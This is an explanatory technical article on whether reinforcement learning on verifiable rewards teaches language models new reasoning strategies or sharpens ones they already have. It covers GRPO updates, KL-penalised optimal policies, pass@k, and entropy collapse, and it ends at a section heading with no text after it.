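# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards discover new strategies or sharpen existing ones?

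## The training method and the two readings of what it does

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program marks each attempt. Training then makes responses like those that passed more likely and responses like those that failed less likely. Developers use RLVR to build reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

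Researchers disagree about whether this training sharpens existing strategies or discovers new ones. On the sharpening reading, training raises the probability of correct responses that the model already produced within a practical number of attempts. On the discovery reading, the trained model produces correct responses that the starting model does not produce within that number of attempts. If training only sharpens, anyone can preview the trained model by sampling the starting model often enough, but if it discovers, this preview will miss some of the correct responses.

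A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. In reinforcement learning this distribution is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A rollout is one sampled response or, for an agent that acts over many turns, one full episode.

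The base model is the model an RLVR run starts from. In many mathematics experiments it has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Coding experiments more often start from a model with some fine-tuning on example answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training on code directly from a pretrained model tends to be unstable. Even a model described as only pretrained may be partly fine-tuned already. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the Qwen2.5-Math base models, a popular choice for RLVR experiments, scored about 60% higher when prompted with the bare question than with the customary worked examples. They suspect that the pretraining text included questions joined to their answers.

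The last piece is the verifier, a program that takes the problem and the response and returns a reward $r$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its average reward over the training problems. Because the verifier checks only the final answer, a response that reaches the correct answer through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

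### One update, step by step

Many RLVR runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts on the same problem.

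Suppose the model produces a group of 8 rollouts for one problem and the verifier accepts 2 of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each rollout then gets an advantage, a score for how much better it did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

For the two correct rollouts this is 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and for the six wrong ones it is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (The figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the squared deviations by 7 rather than 8 gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

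Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so if a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, the update reinforces those steps too.

The algorithm now changes $\theta$ to increase the following quantity, given here in the form that DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

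Here $G$ is the group size, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current model divided by its probability when it was sampled. The sum increases when the model raises the probability of a rollout with a positive advantage or lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage. Clipping keeps each step small. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, once a correct rollout's probability has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the sum. The model then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

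The last term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference's. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model at the center of the 2025 report, DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty never kept the model close to its base for long. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, reasoning that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. A related quantity, the entropy of a policy, measures how spread out its responses are. It is zero if the model always gives the same response and high if many responses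 are about equally likely.

If none of the 8 rollouts is correct, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator in the advantage formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and all eight advantages are 0. The group then contributes nothing to learning, and neither does a group with 8 correct rollouts. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot improve a base model that cannot sample even one correct response, because there is no reward signal.

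On hard problems, every rollout in a group often fails. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. At $p$ = 1%, that is 92% of groups of 8 and 53% of groups of 64, the group size used in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained with groups of 16 and went through its questions about 1.6 times, or roughly 26 rollouts per question. A question that the model solves once in a thousand tries had about a 2.5% chance of yielding any success in that run.

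RLVR may be able to do more than sharpen, because the model changes during training. Progress on easier problems can raise the success rate on a hard one before the model trains on it, and by the thousandth step the rollouts come from a policy that may differ noticeably from the base model. *DeepSeekMath* contains a small demonstration of this effect. It compares two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, one sampling them from the initial model throughout and the other from the current model. The two versions performed about equally early on, but the one trained on fresh samples then did clearly better.

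Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much weight rare solutions get. When 1 of 8 rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, but when 2 are correct, each gets +1.73. Liu and colleagues treat the division as a bias because it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, and they remove it in their variant, Dr. GRPO. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that removing it gives less weight to problems with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones the model can learn the most from.

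### Counting what a model can solve

Average accuracy should rise under both readings, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a problem is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The average of pass@k over a set of problems is called the coverage at $k$.

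Coverage at large $k$ can rank two models in the opposite order to single-try accuracy. Model A might solve half the problems in a set 90% of the time and the other half never, while model B solves every problem 5% of the time. On a single try, A scores 45% and B scores 5%. With 100 tries per problem, A reaches 50% and B more than 99%.

In practice $p$ is unknown and has to come from samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the standard estimator. Draw $n$ responses, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ that are correct, and compute

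$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized subsets of the $n$ responses that contain no correct one. In the earlier group, with $n = 8$ and $c = 2$, there are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to choose $k = 4$ responses, and $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ of them use only wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Substituting the observed accuracy of 0.25 for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.68. This substitution consistently underestimates pass@k, which is why the 2021 paper uses the subset formula instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an evaluator can compute pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 from the same 200 responses.

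Pass@k counts correct final answers, so a model given enough tries may guess the right number. This is a problem in mathematics but much less so in programming, where a response is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues, who made the best-known comparison of base and trained models at large $k$, therefore read a sample of the mathematical working by hand.

### Where the expectation of discovery came from

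Reinforcement learning has a record of finding strategies that nobody programmed. A well-known example is move 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In the conference slides for their paper, Yue and colleagues present the move as a groundbreaking strategy that the program found on its own, and ask whether language models have had their "AlphaGo moment" yet. They are cautious about the comparison because the space of possible responses for a language model is far larger than the space of Go games, and because a language model relies on its pretraining to find any reward in that space.

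To many readers, the *DeepSeek-R1* report of January 2025 seemed to show reinforcement learning discovering new strategies. DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, with rewards for correct answers and correct format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking. In the report's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and starts to re-examine its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a sign that a model can develop advanced problem-solving strategies by itself if it is given the right incentives.

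DeepSeek also found that the frequency of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which gave the model more room to write such words. DeepSeek attributes a jump in both response length and performance to that change.

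Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised doubts within weeks in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave a range of base models, with no reinforcement learning, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and sampled eight responses per problem at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). Phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" appeared in responses from every model family except Llama. Much of this reflection was superficial. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of it occurred in responses that ended up wrong, and in some cases reflection led the model to abandon a correct answer. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, and described the training as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection.

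They had not yet tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek started. In their March paper, they ran it on 500 MATH problems and found that it also produced "Aha" and "wait." They found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base, but that its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. They also traced part of the growth in response length to the training algorithm. GRPO in its original form divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, and wrong answers grow longer.

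This evidence makes the trained model's reflective vocabulary unsurprising. It gives much less support to the claim that the base model could use reflection to solve the problems the trained model solves, and the finding about superficial reflection suggests that it often could not.

DeepSeek's own papers also contain the sharpening reading. The earlier *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the majority answer among $K$ samples without improving pass@K, and concluded that the gain seemed to come from promoting correct responses the model could already produce. The starting model there was already fine-tuned, and the reward came from a learned model, so this was not quite RLVR. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* says that pretraining exposed the base model to much written reasoning, which enabled it to generate plausible candidates for reinforcement learning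 to select and improve.

### Four senses of "new"

Part of the dispute is about the word. A response might be new because the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero, which puts it outside the model's exact support. Almost nothing is new in this sense. The standard output layer of a language model gives every token some probability above zero, so every finite response has some probability too, if an absurdly small one. Yue and colleagues make the same point with a cruder model: given an astronomical number of tries, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would hit on a correct solution. (Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens do create true zeros, but those belong to the sampling rule and change with it.)

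A more useful definition counts a response as new if the base model does not produce it in a stated number of samples. A model's empirical support is the set of problems it solves at least once in that many samples. A claim of discovery is incomplete without the number of samples, because it can determine whether a response counts as new. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries on average has an 88% chance of going unsolved in 128 samples, a 36% chance in 1,024, and almost no chance in 10,000.

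People also call a solution new when its steps are familiar but their combination is not. Suppose a proof needs five moves, and the base model makes each of them at the right point 10% of the time. If the moves are independent, the model produces the whole proof once in 100,000 tries on average. Someone sampling from the base model will probably never see the proof, even though it contains no new steps.

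Finally, "new" sometimes means only that a behavior has become more frequent. The fivefold to sevenfold rise in reflective words is new in this sense, but the rise alone does not prove that the behavior is new in any stronger sense.

Because these senses differ, two authors can accept the same data and write opposite abstracts. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 2,000 tries and the trained model solves it half the time. One author writes that the base model could already solve the problem and that training made the solution a thousand times more frequent. The other writes that training produced a new capability, because 100 tries with the base model would have yielded no solution 95% of the time. They agree on the numbers, but the case counts as discovery at 100 samples and as sharpening at 10,000.

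The argument over the "aha moment" was partly of this kind. The word "wait" can be nearly absent early in training and still be present in the base model. Which sense matters depends on the use. An evaluator who samples a base model to learn what its trained successor might do needs to know what turns up in the number of samples she can draw. Someone making a limit argument, which reasons from the policy that would maximize reward to the behavior of an actual trained system, needs to know whether training could have reached that policy.

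## What a reward-maximizing policy would look like

With unlimited search and training, a model would reach the optimal policy, the one that maximizes the training objective. When the reward is 0 or 1, a few lines of algebra give this policy, which depends on whether the objective includes a KL penalty.

Both derivations assume an unrestricted policy, one that can assign any probabilities to the responses to one prompt without affecting its responses to others. Because the objective is an average over prompts, each prompt can then be optimized separately, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states explicitly in its proof. One prompt is therefore enough to show how the optimum behaves.

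Suppose the prompt has two correct responses. The base model gives response A, a standard solution, a probability of 0.09, and gives response B, a less common one, a probability of 0.01. Every other response is wrong, so the base success rate $p$ is 0.10. (Real prompts have far more correct responses, since every rewording counts as another one.)

### Without a KL penalty

If β is zero, the objective is the probability of a correct response. Any policy that never gives a wrong response reaches the maximum of 1. If A and B are both correct, a policy that always answers A scores 1, as does one that always answers B or any mixture of the two. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this as a degeneracy in which infinitely many distributions maximize the objective.

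This objective doesn't include the base model. A policy that maximizes it gives only correct responses, but we can't infer how varied they are or whether the base model would ever have produced them.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward without a KL penalty turns a language model into a degenerate distribution that generates a small set of top-scoring sequences. They were writing about rewards that represent human preferences, where one response may well score above all the others. They add that if several responses tie for the top score, only those receive probability. Under a 0/1 reward, all correct responses tie, so an optimal policy gives no probability to wrong responses but can spread it across all the correct ones.

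*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-return objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. But with a 0/1 reward, a policy that always gives the same correct response and a policy that varies among correct responses both achieve the maximum expected return. Any pull toward a single correct response must therefore come from how training reaches that maximum.

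### With a KL penalty

Now let β be positive and let the base model, written $\pi_0$, serve as the reference. For a policy $q$ over the responses $y$, the objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

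Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Todorov and, independently, Kappen, and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues gave it a Bayesian interpretation, in which the base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty then approximates a known distribution, which one could in principle sample from without training.

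With a 0/1 reward, the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every correct response and 1 for every wrong one. The success rate at the optimum is

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

In terms of odds, the optimum multiplies the base model's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$.

In the example, let β be 0.1, so that the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,026. Then $Z$ = 0.90 + 0.10 × 22,026 ≈ 2,203.5, and the success rate rises from 0.10 to about 0.9996. Response A ends with a probability of 0.8996 and response B with 0.09996. Their ratio is still 9 to 1, because both received the same factor. The objective can be compared across several policies:

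| Policy | Success rate | KL from base | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| Always B | 1 | 4.61 | 0.5395 |
| Always A | 1 | 2.41 | 0.7592 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 1 | 2.30 | 0.7697 |
| Optimum | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 0.7698 |

The fourth policy is the base model with its wrong responses removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. He proves that the optimum converges to the filtered model as β approaches zero, and that the filtered model is the closest to the base model of all policies that are always correct. Anyone with the base model and the verifier can sample from it by drawing from the base model until a response is correct. In the example, this takes ten draws on average.

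The table also shows that the penalty barely protects B. Dropping B entirely lowers the objective by 0.0105, which is β times the difference in KL. At β = 0.001, the drop would be about 0.0001. Dymetman notes that, in general, the gap in the objective between two fully correct policies shrinks to zero as β does, although its sign never changes. The optimum keeps the ratio exactly, but a policy that has lost B may score almost as well.

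Keeping the ratio also has a drawback, because correct responses that were rare stay rare. Suppose the same prompt had a third correct response, an original method to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million. At the optimum its probability would be only about one in 100,000, because A and B would take up nearly all the probability. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) calls KL regularization a "double-edged sword" for a similar reason, because it preserves diversity but can hold back a valid option that the base model considers unlikely. Another drawback is that if B were a lucky guess that the verifier accepts, the optimum would make it ten times more frequent, just as it does the sound solution.

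### The threshold for rare solutions

When the base model hardly ever succeeds, the optimal policy can still fail most of the time. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and β still at 0.1, its success rate is only about 0.02, a 20,000-fold increase over the base model.

The threshold is roughly $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, where the optimum succeeds about half the time. Moving all of the probability onto correct responses raises the reward by at most 1 and adds a penalty of about $\beta\log(1/p)$. The gain exceeds the penalty when $p$ is greater than $e^{-1/\beta}$. For β = 0.1, the threshold is about one in 22,000. *DeepSeekMath* uses β = 0.04, which lowers it to about one in 70 billion.

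At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the threshold is $e^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-434}$. By comparison, a model that guessed a three-digit answer at random would be right about once in a thousand tries. Training problems are unlikely to fall below this threshold, so the penalty barely restrains the optimal policy. DeepSeek also replaced the reference periodically, which loosens the penalty further. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, every round would multiply the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ again, and $n$ rounds would have the same effect as one round with the penalty at β/n.

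Reweighting is therefore not always sharpening in the sense used here. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy raises a success rate of one in a million to 99.8%. A thousand samples from the base model would almost certainly contain no correct response, so at that budget the change counts as discovery, even though the optimal policy only reweights the base model's own responses. When β is small, the formula puts no meaningful limit on discovery. The practical obstacle is finding the rare success, a step the formula leaves out.

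### What GRPO changes

GRPO maximizes a slightly different objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, for large groups, dividing by the rewards' standard deviation amounts to multiplying β by that standard deviation. A 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the penalty's effective weight is at most half its nominal weight, and much less when successes are very rare or very common.

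Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences for repeated rounds of GRPO without clipping. If $p_{n-1}$ is the success rate after one round, the optimal policy for the next round has the success rate

$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)}$$

where $p$ is again the base rate and $\varepsilon$ is here the small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that any success rate at which this sequence settles is higher than the base rate, provided the base rate is strictly between 0 and 1. The square root is never much above 0.5, so the odds grow by a factor of at least about $e^{2/\beta}$. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and β = 0.1, the success rate comes out at 99.8% or more, compared with 2% under the plain objective. A base rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

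GRPO's penalty also differs. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from rollouts, and Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of this estimate matches that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. This reversed penalty is large when the policy abandons responses that the reference produces, but it adds little when the policy moves toward responses that the reference rarely produces, so the exponential formula no longer gives the optimum. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, they find that the better answer ends with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ for any nonzero base probability. At β = 0.04, then the default in a popular training library from Hugging Face, this bound is 99.8%.

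Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that all responses with the same reward still get the same multiplier under the reversed penalty, so the ratio between correct responses doesn't change. With the unscaled 0/1 reward and β = 0.1, the success rate in the example would end at about 0.91, with A and B still at 9 to 1. A base rate of one in a million would end at about 0.90. The threshold therefore appears under only one of these objectives, but all of them give equally rewarded responses the same multiplier.

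Averaging over tokens can also change the effective β. The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so an implementation that averages the penalty over 1,000 tokens but credits the reward to the whole response divides β by 1,000. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of GRPO that averages the reward term and the penalty together, so the division cancels if all responses are equally long. If their lengths differ, tokens in short responses weigh more than tokens in long ones, and no single β describes the trade-off. A reported β is therefore hard to interpret without the code.

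### Why the optimum never lowers pass@k

The penalized optimum multiplies the odds of success by a number greater than 1, so it raises the success rate on every training prompt where the base rate is neither 0 nor 1. Pass@k increases with the success rate for every $k$, so the optimal policy never does worse than the base model on a training prompt, however large $k$ is. Without a penalty, every optimal policy always succeeds on training prompts that have a correct response, so its pass@k on them is 1.

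This holds even for the policy that always answers A, which has lost all its diversity but solves the problem in a single attempt. Losing variety among correct responses cannot by itself lower pass@k on that prompt. Coverage can fall only if the success rate falls on some prompts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time. After training, it always solves the first but solves the second only 0.1% of the time. Average accuracy has risen from 47.5% to just over 50%, but coverage at 100 has fallen from 99.7% to about 55%. Neither unrestricted optimum would produce this result, because both would raise the success rate on the second problem too.

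Experiments do report declines. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), for example, found that pass@k fell in models trained with and without the usual KL term. On training prompts, such a decline is a departure from the unrestricted optimum, so reward maximization alone can't explain it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one, and falling coverage on training prompts is an example of the second.

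Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, also say that optimization causes reinforcement learning to concentrate on a few responses, and point out that the optimal policy has no such tendency. Their toy experiment has 100 possible actions in four equal blocks, with a reward for any action in the first or third block. GRPO ended up covering both rewarded blocks at every positive β they tried. With only 100 actions, though, sampling soon finds every rewarded one, which it would not do for the correct responses to a mathematics problem.

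The result also depends on the reward being correctness. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study training in which the model scores its own responses, with no outside check. They call this process sharpening, but they use the word for any shift toward responses in which the model is more confident, whether or not a verifier would accept them. In their main case the reward is the logarithm of the response's probability under the base model. Putting that reward into the exponential formula gives

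$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, this raises each base probability to the eleventh power, and the 9 to 1 ratio between A and B becomes about 31 billion to 1. If one of the wrong responses had a base probability of 0.30, the optimal policy itself would lose coverage, because that response would get almost all the probability and the success rate would fall from 0.10 to about two in a million.

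Self-training can still work when a model's confidence tracks correctness, and Huang and colleagues found that confidence often does. On the MATH benchmark, correct responses from Phi3.5-Mini tended to have higher likelihoods than wrong ones. They also proved that fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of many samples succeeds when the base model already gives good responses enough probability, and that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring the space of responses. RLVR therefore need not be limited by what sampling from the base model can find if its algorithm searches in another way, but GRPO as described earlier does not explore deliberately.

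### Shared parameters and unseen prompts

A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot adjust its output distribution for each one separately. Korbak and colleagues note that the optimal distribution may lie outside the set the model can represent. The best policy within that set has a weaker guarantee. It must score at least as well as the base model on the penalized objective, because the base model is in the set and incurs no penalty. Its average success rate on the training prompts therefore cannot be lower than the base model's, but its coverage can be. The policy in the two-problem case above scores better than its base model at any β below about 0.34, so exact maximization would choose it if no better policy were available.

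Dymetman argues that this restriction matters more as β falls. In a toy case with three correct and two wrong responses, he compares two imperfect policies. One is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model, while the other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. Based on his figures, the concentrated policy scores higher once β is below about 0.064. A model that cannot represent the filtered distribution may therefore come closest to maximizing the objective by giving up variety. If so, even the best achievable policy could lose some diversity, and longer training would not restore it.

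Many runs have no explicit penalty, or stop long before they converge. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the penalized optimum a reasonable model of such runs, because a policy that starts at the base model and trains for a limited time usually stays close to it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on AI alignment, similarly observes that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a given KL distance. But staying close to the base model is only weak evidence that a policy follows the formula. In the table, the policy that always answers A is 2.41 from the base model and the one that keeps the 9 to 1 ratio is 2.30, so distance barely distinguishes them.

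This analysis applies only to prompts in the training set. Other prompts do not enter the objective, so an unrestricted policy could maximize it and still do anything on them. A trained model's behavior on new problems depends on how its parameters generalize, yet most comparisons of base and trained models use new problems.

In Mroueh's own experiment, success rates fell far short of what his recursion predicts. He trained the already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems with β = 0.1, and sampled 50 responses to each of 1,319 test questions. Average success rose from 21% to 37.5%, whereas the recursion predicts at least 99.8% on any question with a base rate above one in a million. Success rates barely changed on questions with no initial successes, which he reads as agreement with the theory. But a question that the model solves 2% of the time has a 36%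 chance of showing no success in 50 samples, so some of these questions probably had base rates above zero, and for those the theory predicts near-certain success. The run made only one pass through the training data, which did not include the test questions, so the shortfall could come from unfinished optimization, incomplete generalization, or both.

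## Why trained models lose diversity and miss rare solutions

Training moves toward higher reward in small steps rather than directly to the optimal policy. Each step is based on a few rollouts, and these steps favor solutions that are already common, so two correct solutions can earn the same reward but gain probability at very different speeds.

### Common solutions gain faster

A language model computes a score called a logit for each option, and the softmax function makes each option's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. Suppose for simplicity that every complete response $y$ has its own logit $z(y)$. If $J$ is the mean reward, the gradient of $J$ with respect to that logit is

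$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(y)} = \pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$$

In the earlier prompt, correct response A has a probability of 0.09, correct response B has 0.01, and the mean reward is 0.10. The gradient is 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 for A and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for B. Both logits rise, but A's rises nine times as fast, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grows beyond its initial 9 to 1.

With very small steps and exact gradients, $e^{-z(B)} - e^{-z(A)}$ and the sum of all the logits both stay constant, which determines how the probabilities change during training. If we treat all the wrong responses as one, then by the time the success rate reaches 99%, A has a probability of about 0.986 and B about 0.004, a ratio of roughly 240 to 1. B is now less likely than it was in the base model, even though the verifier always accepts it. Real models have logits for tokens rather than whole responses, and they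 share parameters between responses, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its logits. This removes the factor $\pi(y)$, so with a learning rate of $\eta$, each logit changes by $\eta\,(r(y) - J)$. That change is 0.9η for both A and B, so their ratio stays at 9 to 1. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) uses the fact that natural-gradient training multiplies each base probability by an exponential of its reward, which is the same form as the penalized optimum with training time in place of 1/β. A run that followed the natural gradient and stopped early would therefore reach the penalized optimum for some β, while a run that followed the ordinary gradient generally would not.

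Sampling makes the imbalance worse. Both calculations average over every possible response, but an actual update uses only a few. A group of 8 rollouts contains A 53% of the time and B 8% of the time. With about 26 rollouts per question, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, B would have a 77% chance of never appearing if its probability stayed at 0.01. Whenever A appears without B, the update raises A's probability relative to B's, which makes A more likely to appear in the next group. Even two equally likely solutions can become unequal because one happens to turn up first. Once every rollout succeeds, the model keeps whatever mixture it has reached.

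In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of rare solutions to the same imbalance. They argue that common correct responses receive most of the reinforcement because the model samples them most often.

### When lost variety costs coverage

Losing B does not lower pass@k on this prompt, because A still solves it. Under exact gradients, the success rate $J$ on a prompt with its own logits grows at $\sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y) - J)^2$, which is never negative. Liu concludes that coverage can fall only if prompts share strategies, apart from temporary drops that small groups can cause.

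Suppose algebra solves 60% of the problems in a set, geometry solves the other 40%, and a model picks each method half the time regardless of the problem. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its coverage at 10 is 99.9%. Training rewards algebra more often, so the model shifts toward it. When the model picks algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 58%, but coverage at 10 falls to 86% because the model now tries geometry only one time in ten.

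Liu proves a general version of this trade-off. If each strategy is the only way to solve some prompts, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. If the hardest prompts also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one in pass@$k$ at some large $k$.

These conditions are strong. In Liu's model, the policy uses the same mixture of strategies for every prompt, whereas a language model can learn to match its strategy to the problem, for example by using geometry on geometry problems. The paper shows that coverage doesn't fall if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt. Liu's model also fixes the list of strategies from the start, so the paper's conclusion that reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier largely follows from the setup. The model does explain how coverage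 could fall on training prompts, which the unrestricted optimum can't explain.

### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually measure diversity by the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code with no KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

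They found that a simple equation fitted the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. For a given model and dataset, the curve was about the same under three training algorithms. According to the equation, a fall in entropy from 1.0 to 0.5 adds 1.07$a$ to accuracy, while a fall from 0.5 to 0 adds only 0.65$a$. When no entropy is left, accuracy reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. In the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

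The researchers also explain why entropy falls. For a small update that changes each logit by $\Delta z$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y),\ \Delta z(y)\big)$$

When training mostly raises the logits of options that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises if training rewards mostly unlikely options. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, closely followed the rate at which entropy fell, and was higher on easier prompts.

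The early fall in entropy is some evidence for sharpening. In the example with A and B, if a single wrong response had the remaining probability of 0.90, entropy would rise at first because training would move probability away from the model's most likely response. In real runs, entropy falls from the start, which suggests that, on average, the reward favors choices that were already likely under the base model. Cui and colleagues similarly infer that the model's confidence is well calibrated early in training.

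### Is accuracy bought with entropy?

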